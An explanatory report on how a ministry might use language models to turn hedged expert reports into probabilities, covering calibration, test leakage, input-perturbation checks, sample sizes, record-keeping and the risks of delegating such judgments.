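The best model was 25% worse than the existing forecast, but a mix of model and existing forecasts was 3.35% better than the existing forecast alone (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.9%). The gain was small, but the models had no access to search, and stronger ones might add more. The models helped most where few people had traded or forecast, which is mildly encouraging for an obscure ceasefire that only three teams have studied.

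The researchers also showed the models the existing human forecast before they made their own. The improvement from combining the two forecasts then fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072, apparently because the models moved toward the human number, which removed some of the disagreement that had made them useful. This gives the ministry another reason to collect the model's own forecast in a separate session, without the reports, as it already should when checking for prior leakage.

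With a learned λ of 0.2, combining the embassy's 0.70 with the model's 0.10 would give 0.58. This could well be a better forecast than either, but it isn't a reading of the embassy's report, and the output should not label it as one.

### Correcting numbers that are regularly wrong

Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge too much. When the right probability is about 0.85, a model may answer 0.60 (they suspect this comes from training on human ratings of its answers). An error that keeps going in the same direction is fairly easy to correct. Recalibration compares past forecasts with outcomes, finds the adjustment that would have made them match, and applies it to new forecasts. A common version, Platt scaling, works on log odds:

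corrected log odds = *a* × original log odds + *b*

Suppose a system gave a probability of 0.60 to 100 past events, of which 70 happened, and 0.30 to another 100, of which 20 happened. Multiplying the log odds of each forecast by *a* = 1.78 and adding *b* = 0.12 turns 0.60 into 0.70 and 0.30 into 0.20, which matches how often the events happened. A new forecast of 0.67 has log odds of 0.71. The same correction raises them to 1.38, which is a probability of 0.80. When *b* is zero and *a* is above one, the correction is the same as extremizing.

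Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses. That is about as much as the models on ForecastBench improved in a year.

The correction only works if the past forecasts resemble the new ones. The invented system above was underconfident, so its probabilities had to move away from 0.5. The intelligence reports that Stastny and Lehner studied were overconfident, since only eight of the 24 events that readers put near 0.70 happened. Recalibrating on those reports would turn 0.70 into 0.33. A ministry that applied a correction fitted to an underconfident forecasting bot to its embassies' overconfident reports would make the overconfidence worse.

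It would also need a lot of reports. With 24 cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 53%. Tiwari and colleagues have their program return the existing forecast unchanged until it has at least 150 resolved questions from all sources together. After that, it blends each source's weights with the overall weights, giving the two equal influence once the source has 50 resolved questions. An embassy that makes ten checkable forecasts a year would take five years to reach 50. The ministry could start sooner by pooling its embassies' forecasts, if it is willing to assume that the embassies make similar mistakes. A new model may give more or less cautious probabilities than the old one, so the ministry would have to collect at least some of the record again if it changed models.

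Recalibration can also hide prior leakage. In the earlier example with a leakage weight of 0.25, a model converted the same "probably" to 0.52 for a ceasefire it rated likely to hold and to 0.73 for an event it rated likely to happen. The correction uses only these two numbers, so it can't account for the fact that they came from the same word. With the values above, it would change them to 0.57 and 0.87, widening the gap.

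The system's overall record might still look excellent. If 57% of the events it puts at 0.57 happen, the system will pass a calibration check, and an official may conclude that it reads reports well. But a leaked reading contains the model's own opinion, which is real information about the world, and recalibration uses that information wherever it comes from. To catch the problem, the ministry has to compare the readings from before recalibration with what human readers make of the same text.

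### Tests that give away the answer

All these scores are reliable only if the system had no information about the outcomes. Researchers like to test on past events because they can score the results immediately, but this makes it hard to ensure that the model has no access to the outcome. Alur and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paleka and colleagues on how difficult it is to enforce a cut-off date reliably.

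One way answers can leak into a test is through the model's training data. The data for a model trained in 2026 may include the result of an election that the model has to predict as if it were 2024. Developers publish cut-off dates for their models, but the dates are estimates, and later stages of training can add newer facts. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's cut-off to fall at least 31 days before the question's forecast date, but acknowledge that even this can't prove the outcome was absent from the training data.

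Search results can also reveal the outcome of a past question. A system can restrict its searches to articles from before a certain date, but a web page with an old date may have a new paragraph or a sidebar with current headlines. In the AIA Forecaster's searches, 1.65% of results contained information from after the cut-off. Even this small share matters because a system reads many results for each question, and one headline is enough to reveal the outcome. The researchers therefore also ran the system on 64 live markets, where nobody could know the outcome. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the market prices, but the researchers say 64 questions are too few to tell which was better.

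The choice of questions can reveal the answer even if the model sees no text written after the questions were asked. Suppose that in December 2026 a researcher collects resolved questions that were first asked in January. One asks whether a truce will collapse before 2030. If the truce were still holding, the question would be unresolved and so left out of the set. The answer must therefore be yes. A model that has learned this pattern would appear better at predicting disasters than it is.

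There are two good ways around these problems. One is to use questions about future events and wait for the outcomes, as in ForecastBench and FutureEval. This rules out contamination, but nobody can later rerun the test under the same conditions, because the web will have changed. The other is to use resolved questions and have systems research them in a frozen copy of the internet. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a set of 1,907 such questions. The frozen copy keeps later information out of the search results, but a newer model may have already learned the outcomes in training.

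*AI forecasting in 2026* argued that leakage or luck could still explain the claimed parity between models and superforecasters, and noted that live leaderboards at the time showed no such parity. Live results from the summer of 2026 have largely removed that objection. But leakage and luck are still as much of a problem as before when a ministry tests a model on its own archive of old reports.

### From forecasting questions to expert reports

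A model that scores well on these leaderboards may still answer the minister's question badly, for several reasons. FutureEval's questions include how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Thousands of journalists and analysts write publicly about these topics, whereas the embassy's evidence may be a conversation with a colonel that no search will find.

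Good accuracy on average also doesn't guarantee accuracy in every field. Alexander notes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September.

The minister may want a conditional probability, the chance of a collapse if the ministry pays for the monitors. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, specialists thought models were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Even a perfect answer could mislead, because if ministries tend to fund monitors where a truce already looks shaky, funded truces will collapse more often and the monitors will seem to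 do harm.

Another difference is the prompts behind the scores. Metaculus gives all its own bots the same prompt, which includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for a model making its own forecast, but it could cause prior leakage if the ministry reused the prompt for reading reports.

No published study appears to have had models infer probabilities from expert prose and then scored them against both the probabilities the experts had in mind and the outcomes. Both comparisons are needed because if a model reads 0.70 where the expert meant 0.85, and the event doesn't happen, someone looking only at the outcome might conclude that the model should have gone lower, when its reading was already too low. Stastny and Lehner had the outcomes but not the experts' intended probabilities.

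The data for a better study may already exist. The Canadian intelligence unit put numerical probabilities beside its verbal judgments for eight years, in effect recording what its analysts meant. Someone with access could remove the numbers, have a model estimate probabilities from the wording, and compare its estimates with the analysts' numbers and with what happened.

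## Testing a system before relying on it

Suppose an official has to approve or reject the ministry's system before anyone uses it. The outcomes won't be known for years, but the official can change one thing in the input, run the system again and check whether the output is what it should be. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) describes two kinds of test that work this way. In an invariance test, the change should not affect the output, while in a directional expectation test, it should move the output in a known direction.

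### Eight changes to the input

The expected results in this table are for the ceasefire, where a faithful system converts Report A to 0.70 and averages the three reports to get 0.67.

| Change to the input | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the report | "No report supplied", with no number | The system is presenting the model's own forecast as a reading |
| Mask names and places | Report A stays near 0.70 | The model is using what it knows about this conflict, or the masking removed something a reader needs |
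| Replace "probably" with stronger and weaker hedges, one at a time | The reading rises and falls with the hedge and stays close to human readings | The model is ignoring or misreading the hedge |
| Reverse the conclusion, so that the truce will "probably hold" | Report A falls to about 0.30 | The number comes from the subject or the model's belief, and not from the conclusion |
| Shuffle the reports | The pooled answer stays near 0.67 | A report's position affects its weight |
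| Add an exact copy of one report | The pooled answer stays near 0.67 | The system is counting repetition as evidence |
| Reword the prompt but ask the same question | No change | The number depends on accidents of phrasing |
| Use a model from another company | Similar readings | The passage is ambiguous, or one of the models has misread it |

A system that gives its own forecast should behave differently in some of these tests. With no report, it should return its prior of 0.10, and masking the country's name may reasonably change its answer.

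The official should first run the unchanged input about ten times. If the readings of Report A already range from 0.67 to 0.73, a shift of 0.02 after masking is within the normal variation between runs. Jhang measured this variation by repeating every condition for 20 pairs of scenes and statements, and before the main experiment set five percentage points as the smallest shift of interest. The official should also set a tolerance in advance, because it is easy to excuse a failure after seeing it. The tests need several dozen reports, including some whose conclusions are far from the model's own forecasts.

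### Removing the report, or only its names

The test without a report also gives a baseline for the other tests. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a biological hypothesis before showing them any evidence, then added experimental results one at a time. This let them separate the models' prior assumptions from the effect of the evidence.

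Masking names and dates is harder to interpret. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which tests models as stock traders, hides the company names, the dates, both or neither to find out which triggers the model's prior knowledge. It keeps each false name the same within a test and changes it between tests, so the model can follow each company through a test but can't learn which company a false name stands for. The ministry could do the same with the names of armed groups and the dates in its reports.

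However, masking names can remove part of a report's meaning. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs may signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but they may signal good cost control at a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

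Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the chance of a credit downgrade in the next twelve months. Its estimates were better when it read the original transcripts than when it read copies with numbers, names and places masked. This held even for calls after the model's training data ended, so the data could not have included the outcomes. Restoring the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered more of the lost information than restoring the places did. More than half of the loss came from passages that the model still cited after masking but interpreted differently.

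A changed reading is therefore a reason to investigate, not an automatic failure. The official can give both versions of the report to human readers. If their readings move by about as much as the model's, the masking probably removed something important. If only the model's reading moves, prior leakage is more likely. An unchanged reading isn't conclusive either, because Wu and colleagues cite research showing that models can often work out the masked names and dates from the remaining text.

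### Changing the hedge and reversing the conclusion

For the hedge test, the official could write versions of Report A with "almost certainly", "probably" and "probably not", leaving everything else alone. Suppose careful readers put these at 0.93, 0.70 and 0.30. A model with a leakage weight of 0.25 and an own forecast of 0.10 would return 0.80, 0.52 and 0.23. These are in the right order, so the official has to check the levels as well. (The same data can be used to estimate the leakage weight.)

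Reversing the conclusion is another check on the level. If "will probably break down" means a 0.70 chance of collapse, "will probably hold" should mean a 0.30 chance of collapse, and the two readings should add up to about 1. With the same leakage they would be 0.52 and 0.23, for a total of only 0.75. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies similar checks to models' own forecasts, using negated and paraphrased questions.

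The official should also reverse the supporting evidence, because a report that expects the truce to hold but mentions only that neither side has withdrawn its heavy weapons would puzzle a human reader too. Someone should read the altered reports before the test, since even published test items contain mistakes. When Jhang checked 20 sentences that were supposed to make a statement more or less likely, 17 matched their labels, two seemed to have no effect and one had the opposite effect.

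### Shuffling and copying reports

Three reports can go into a prompt in six orders, so the official can try them all. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six models answered biomedical questions using two documents that contradicted each other. Reversing their order changed the answer in 11 to 25% of cases, depending on the model, and every model was more accurate when the correct document came first. Order can also affect summaries written before anyone asks for a probability. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that models' summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to the first article in the input.

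For the duplicate test, the official adds an exact copy of Report A to the file. The pooled answer should stay near 0.67, because the embassy has learned nothing new. A rise to 0.78 shows that the system is counting repetition as evidence. The tempered formula would produce exactly this error if it kept α at 1/3 and treated the copy as a fourth report:

−0.85 + (1.69 + 1.69 + 1.25 + 1.69)/3 = 1.26, a probability of 0.78

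A plain average can hide the same mistake, because counting Report A twice gives 0.675, which looks like a pass. The official should therefore also copy a report that disagrees with the others. If the monitors had said 0.10, the three reports would average 0.50, and a copy of the monitors' report would lower the average to 0.40. If the system combines the reports as independent evidence, a copy of Report A raises the probability only from 0.98 to just above 0.99, so the official should also check the log odds, which rise by 1.69.

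*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports this test on four models, using 80 false claims about invented people. Without a news report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted after seeing one report, three identical copies from different outlets, or the same three copies with a note that they all came from one source.

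| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 accepted more claims when given three copies of a report instead of one, and the increase was far too large to be chance. The increase was not statistically significant for either Gemini model. The note made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. It affected Gemini 2.5 Pro too much, because three copies of a report should count the same as one, and this model had accepted 64% of the claims when given a single report.

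Software can remove exact copies before they reach the model, but reworded copies are harder to find. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions that three language models had rewritten. The official should therefore repeat the test with a paraphrase of Report A.

Telling the model to count each source only once can correct double counting, but it can also make the model ignore real evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, set up so that the researchers could calculate the correct probability. Counting each source once was exactly right when its reports were copies, but it discarded evidence when the reports shared a source and made independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 such cases. Their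 answers had been almost exactly right before the instruction, but were typically about 21 percentage points off after it.

A system that ignores every second report from the embassy would pass the duplicate test for the wrong reason, so the test needs a counterpart in which the second report is based on new evidence. The pooled answer should stay the same after the copy and change after the new report.

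### Rewording the prompt and changing the model

A system can give the same answer ten times in a row, then a different one when someone rewords the prompt. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found this when models chose genes for further study from fixed data. Two similar prompts each produced very stable lists, but the two lists differed. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been reasonable. For a fair test, every version of the official's prompt needs to ask for the report authors' view of a collapse, not the model's.

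A second model is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because the official then knows which passages to give to human readers. Agreement is weaker evidence. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Kohli in which nine models from seven families acted as judges and together provided about as much information as two independent votes. Kawada and Kellis warn that models may also share a source of documents or a software tool, which makes their agreement even less informative.

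If the order of the reports affects the result, the ministry can easily fix this by having the model read each report in a separate session and using a program to combine the numbers. But it should reject a system that fails the hedge or reversal test, because a formula can't recover a judgment the model misread.

### When nobody can observe the right answer

Some probabilities can never be checked against an outcome, such as the chance that an attacker with certain skills could break into a particular hospital. Lorenz and Fritz developed a way to evaluate systems that estimate such probabilities in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasoning and then revise. A language model played all five experts, including a malware specialist and a threat analyst, as well as the mediator who wrote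 the summary. The panel's answer was the average of the final estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz's abstract lists three necessary conditions for trusting such a panel: it should do well on similar quantities that researchers can check, respond properly to evidence, and agree with human experts. In the paper itself, however, failing either of the first two disqualifies a system, while agreement with human experts counts only as supporting evidence, because they can be wrong.

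The researchers checked the panel against the known success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one rate at a time and had the panel estimate it from the other results and a description of the agent. In the February 2026 version of the paper, estimated and actual rates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

The names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark were hidden to test how the models responded to evidence. On the benchmark Cybench, the correlation fell from above 0.85 to around zero or below, as it should, because the names and descriptions were the evidence. On BountyBench it fell only to about 0.82, since the remaining numbers still revealed a pattern. A later version of the paper adds a test much like removing the report. When the models had to state the Cybench rates from memory, their average errors were 18.9 and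 13.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 when they had the other results and the descriptions. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain the panel's accuracy.

The simulated panels repeated a study in which cybersecurity experts had estimated an attacker's chance of developing malware with help from AI systems of five different abilities. Two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by only 5.0 points, so it must have differed from the other by at least 11.6. Matching one human panel is encouraging, but it doesn't show which panel is right when the two disagree this much.

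### The right order at the wrong level

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Suppose four reports imply 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and a system returns 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The correlation is 1, even though every reading is 20 points too low. In the malware study, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the five cases in the same order as the human panel that GPT-5.1 had matched, but its estimates differed from that panel's by an average of 12.8 points, mostly because they were higher.

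Lorenz and Fritz found a clearer example when the panels estimated the average ransom that attackers receive. The worksheet gave an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, and said that 30% of victims pay. The human experts worked from $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts in each model's panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. Their estimates still rose as the AI system in the scenario became more capable, so checking only the direction of change would not have revealed the problem. Comparing the two models would not have revealed it either, since both made the same mistake. After the researchers clarified the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

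A model can rank hypotheses fairly well and still give inaccurate probabilities. In Igoe and colleagues' test, half of the hypotheses were true. For a randomly chosen pair of one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 gave the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.50. Their probabilities were generally too low. Recalibration can correct this error, but it requires a record of outcomes.

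A system can meet necessary conditions for accuracy and still be inaccurate. Suppose a system always reads "probably" as 0.85 when the embassy means 0.70. It returns nothing for a blank report, gives the same answer after masking or shuffling, and raises or lowers its answer when the hedge changes. It reads the reversed report as 0.15, so the two readings add up to 1. A second model with the same bias would agree with it. The official would discover the error only by comparing the system's readings with people's, and that comparison still wouldn't show whether the embassy's forecasts are accurate.

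### How many resolved questions a comparison needs

Eventually the ministry will want to know whether one system forecasts better than another. Both should answer the same questions, so that for each question the ministry can subtract one Brier score from the other. The average of these differences estimates how much better one system is, and their standard deviation shows how much luck is involved. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate the number of questions such a comparison needs. In its simplest form, the calculation is

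*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the systems are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The ministry needs ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10/0.01)² = 784 resolved questions to detect a Brier difference of 0.01 when the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10.

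| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 125 |

A standard deviation of 0.10 is about right for two systems whose forecasts typically differ by 0.10 on questions with roughly even odds. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) calculates that the average score gap between two such forecasters must exceed 0.02 over 100 questions before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates that an AI forecaster would need about 350 resolved predictions to show an advantage of 0.02 over market prices, and about four times as many to show an advantage of 0.01. Those figures fall between the table's two columns.

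The ministry should estimate the standard deviation from a trial run, since it can vary a lot. In Schneider and Schramm's study of models that discussed their forecasts, the standard deviation of the paired differences in log loss ranged from 0.117 to 0.308, depending on which models took part and what information they had. For the same precision, the comparison with the highest standard deviation would need about seven times as many questions as the one with the lowest.

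The formula also assumes the questions are independent. Twenty forecasts about the same war may all depend on one peace conference, so they provide much less information than twenty forecasts about different countries. If ten embassies each make ten checkable forecasts a year, the ministry will need almost eight years to collect 784, and by then it will have replaced the model several times.

Comparing the system's readings with people's readings is much quicker than checking them against outcomes, because nobody has to wait for events. If the gaps between the system's readings and the human averages have a standard deviation of 0.10, 100 passages are enough to estimate the average gap to within about two percentage points.

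### What to record

The official who approves the system should require it to save a record with every probability. For the ceasefire, part of that record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source sentence | Report A: "The ceasefire will probably break down before the end of the year." |
| Phrase | "Probably", applied to collapse |
| Range | 0.55–0.80 from the US scale; 0.70 used |
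| Prior | 0.30, from the three teams |
| Pooling rule | Average of probabilities, 0.67; with independent evidence, 0.98 |
| Model version | Exact model name, date, settings and full prompt |
| Human changes | Report C changed from 0.55 to 0.60 by the desk officer, with the reason |

The model's written explanation can't replace these entries. In the ransom example, Claude Opus 4.1's simulated experts used the $165,000 figure in their reasoning, but the explanations they submitted contained only phrases like "modest increases". Someone who read only those explanations would have missed the mistake.

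The model version matters because a company can update a model without the ministry noticing. In some of Jhang's experiments, the software checked the model's name and the software's own version and settings against a saved copy before and after every call, and stopped if anything had changed. The ministry could do the same, and repeat the eight tests whenever the model or the prompt changes.

When an official changes a number, the record should keep the old number, the new one and the date. Once enough outcomes are known, the ministry can score both sets of numbers to find out whether the changes improved the forecasts.

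## Delegating the step in policy work

Even a well-tested system changes how a ministry works once officials act on its numbers. People who used to read and debate the embassy's report may now see only a probability of 0.70, and a spending rule may trigger a payment based on that number. Public bodies have disclosed little about using language models this way. The clearest documented use is by researchers who estimate the risks of AI and have used language models in place of some of their experts.

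### Simulated experts in AI risk modelling

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much more damage cyberattackers could do with help from AI. They modelled nine kinds of attack, including ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The team began with values for a world without AI, then needed to know how each value would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security problems up to a certain difficulty.

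Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for the ransomware model. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range for each one. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. A companion paper on the method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), puts the time needed for a single risk model at up to a month of part-time work.

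For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five security experts with different backgrounds. One example persona in the companion paper leads simulated attacks on large companies and cares about what works in practice. Each simulated expert received the value without AI and a description of the hardest problem the attackers' AI could solve. The expert broke that problem into steps, made a first estimate, considered what its range would imply, and gave final numbers. A second round didn't noticeably improve the estimates, so the team used only one round. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

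The ransomware model had both human and simulated estimates, so the team could compare them. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of the other quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large. The gap in total risk can grow this large partly because the estimates are multiplied together. If a panel gets the probability right but estimates each of the other three quantities at half its correct value, its total will be an eighth of the correct total.

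The simulated experts also sometimes gave a smaller increase for a harder problem, although they were told in the prompt that the AI could solve all the easier ones too. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a value only a third of the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

Before using the method widely, Murray and colleagues checked whether the simulated experts could recognise harder problems, gave higher estimates for more capable AI, and responded sensibly to stronger attackers and defenders. The simulated experts passed these checks, and their estimates followed the same trends as one of two human groups' estimates. This shows that the estimates were coherent, but nobody knows the true values. The team advises against using the exact estimates for decisions yet.

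*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed methods of this kind. Murray is one of the paper's authors, so its criticisms come partly from people who developed the method. Some participants worried that researchers had not yet shown simulated experts to be accurate. Human expert groups also disagree with one another, so the standard of comparison is uncertain. The paper adds that training data can bias the estimates, that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular, and that policymakers may distrust a simulated expert even if it forecasts as well as a human one. It recommends combining such estimates with human oversight.

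A simulated expert considers evidence and gives its own forecast in the character of a specialist, whereas the ministry's model has to report what real experts concluded, which is an imputed probability. The 6% gap is therefore not evidence of how well Claude would interpret the embassy's "probably". A persona would also be unsuitable in the ministry's prompt, because it encourages the model to add its own opinions. Circularity is mostly not a concern here, unless the reports are about AI.

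### What public bodies have disclosed

US intelligence has come closest to the ministry's system. The CIA has used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), and its deputy director expects "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that these assistants will help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while humans will still make the important decisions. The agency tested 300 AI projects in a year.

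The IPCC has been more cautious. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) describes plans for a workshop on whether the panel should use AI, and under what safeguards. The panel has a strong reason to consider using AI, because the share of climate studies that its reports cite has fallen from 60% in the first assessment to about 15% in the sixth. But Al Khourdajie argues that the literature tools available in 2025 could not judge the quality of a study or weigh conflicting findings, which the panel's authors must do before they assign a confidence level.

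None of these accounts mentions converting hedged reports into probabilities. An intelligence agency might do this without announcing it, and the practice of one US agency and one climate body is weak evidence of what health or finance ministries do. A ministry that adopts the step should assume there is no public record of others' experience to learn from.

### Why a ministry might want to delegate

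Saving time is the most obvious reason to delegate the step to a model. Suppose a ministry receives 400 reports a year with three forecasts in each, and three people each spend ten minutes reading every forecast. That takes 600 hours, or about four months of one official's time. A model could process them all in an afternoon, and officials could spend their time on the passages where its estimates are uncertain.

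Speed matters most in a crisis. CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" to new technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Schlickenmaier warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that US intelligence agencies could become obsolete if they don't change. Edmondson, however, worries in *Judgment Under tempo* that systems that reward speed and easily read output gradually make it harder for analysts to hold back a judgment. At the ministry, a reading within seconds is very useful to an official deciding whether to evacuate staff tonight, but of little use to one who sets the monitors' budget once a year.

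A model can also be more consistent than a group of people. Some of Lehner and colleagues' readers gave consistently higher numbers than others, so a report's number depended partly on who read it. One model with a fixed prompt applies much the same standard to every embassy's reports. That standard may be wrong, but a consistent error is easier to measure and correct than one that changes with the reader.

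The ministry can rerun the software on old reports to revise the probabilities it drew from them. If it learns that one embassy uses "likely" for anything above 50%, it can have new probabilities for ten years of that embassy's reports by the next morning. The software can also keep a record of how it reached each number, whereas an official who reads a report and tells the minister "about 70%" often leaves no record.

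### Hidden disagreement

Researchers have found that a model's readings vary much less than people's, so a precise number from a model can hide disagreement among readers. In the ransomware study, too, the simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did. The human experts' estimates of total risk grew more uncertain as the AI in the scenario became more capable, but the simulated estimates showed no such pattern.

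Whether this misleads ministers is debatable, and a human summary such as "analysts expect a collapse" also hides disagreement. The ministry can reduce the problem by printing a range of estimates from human readers beside the number. Asking the model for more detail could make the problem worse. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted the value of complicated risk models built on poor data, because the detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

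### Silent updates and shared errors

If a vendor updates its model, the same report may produce a different number the next day. The evidence for this risk is indirect. Researchers have measured large differences between models that read the same words, and Jackson and colleagues cite work that found models inconsistent with one another when supplying probabilities for statistical analyses. It is reasonable to expect versions of one model to differ somewhat too.

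The ministry can insist on a fixed version, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it will still have to change models eventually. Before each change, it could run the old and new models on the same 100 passages and, if the average probability differs, tell everyone who uses the numbers.

Agencies that use the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose the foreign, defence, aid and finance ministries each estimate the probability a report implies, then average their numbers. If their errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.05, because some of the mistakes cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.08. If all four ministries use one model and make exactly the same mistake, it stays at 0.10. Their numbers also match in that case, and the ministers might find the agreement reassuring.

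Researchers have measured shared errors among models on other tasks, as in the experiment where nine judges were worth about two independent votes. The claim that government agencies would converge in the same way rests on argument. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University makes one version of it in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay in the CIA's journal (CIA, 2026). She worries that AI will push analysts toward the most common interpretation, and recommends using several models together with human judgment.

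A shared model's errors are easier to measure, though, than the assumptions shared by officials who trained together. If four ministries use one model and discover that it assigns "unlikely" a probability five percentage points too high, they can all make the same correction. Sharing a model is dangerous mainly when the ministries treat their matching numbers as independent.

### Writing for the model

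The people who write reports will learn how the system works. An ambassador who knows that "probably" becomes 0.70 and that the ministry releases money above 0.75 will be tempted to write "very likely" instead. An author could also repeat the main claim, adopt a more authoritative tone or arrange for a second office to send the same findings. Du and colleagues measured how tone affects what models accept, and Metales and colleagues measured the effect of repeated reports. The claim that officials would exploit these weaknesses is inferred from their incentives.

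Ambassadors have always chosen their words to persuade ministers, but a minister can notice when an ambassador has become oddly insistent. A program that only looks up the value of "very likely" has no such check. How an author can manipulate the resulting probability depends on the procedure. A fixed table is the easiest to exploit with a single word because every author can look up its value, but tone and repetition don't affect the result. When a model reads the report freely, a single word is harder to exploit, but tone and repetition can change the probability.

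Scoring forecasts discourages exaggeration only slightly. An ambassador who believes the chance is 0.55 expects a Brier score of about 0.25 for reporting it honestly and 0.27 for claiming 0.70. The ministry would need hundreds of forecasts to detect that difference, and the ambassador may care far more about the money than the score. It is safer for an official to read the full report whenever funds would be released because of its number, and to ask what evidence justifies the phrase.

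### Reviewers who accept the number

Most proposals for using AI in government keep a human reviewer, but the reviewer may approve whatever the model produces. Pfaff argues that analysts will give AI text too much weight because it sounds authoritative, and that those short of time may accept it uncritically. The essay includes no measurements of either effect. Murray and colleagues raise a related concern about their own work, that experts who review a finished risk model may stay closer to its values than if they had built it themselves.

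The companion paper includes a small test of this. The researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly replacing three of them and their supporting reasons with false ones. The expert objected to all three.

Three planted errors are too few to show how reliably a reviewer catches false estimates. A reviewer who caught only half of them would still catch all three one time in eight. The test also used only one expert, who reviewed estimates for a world without AI, not a language model's readings. A leaked reading of 0.52 may be harder to spot than an invented probability with an invented reason, because 0.52 is not an absurd interpretation of a hedged report.

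The ministry could run the same test continuously. If it plants one false reading in every fifty and the reviewers start catching fewer of them, it will know that they have stopped checking properly. It should also limit how much each person reviews. Murray's team wanted simulated experts because its models needed thousands of estimates, yet a single human expert checked all the values for the effect of AI. One person is unlikely to have given each value much thought.

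### Who answers for the number

Suppose the ministry acts on the model's estimate of 0.70 and the ceasefire holds. The embassy can point out that it wrote "probably" and gave no number. The vendor sold a general-purpose model, the analyst ran approved software, and the minister followed the spending rule. Each acted reasonably, but none of them decided that "probably" meant 0.70.

Policy work already involves delegation. Martin, in *ai and expertise*, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and sense-making to a service that can observe what they cannot. A minister can summon an analyst, ask what would change the analyst's mind, and remember the answer next time. A model can also produce an answer to that question, but it can't bear responsibility for a mistake.

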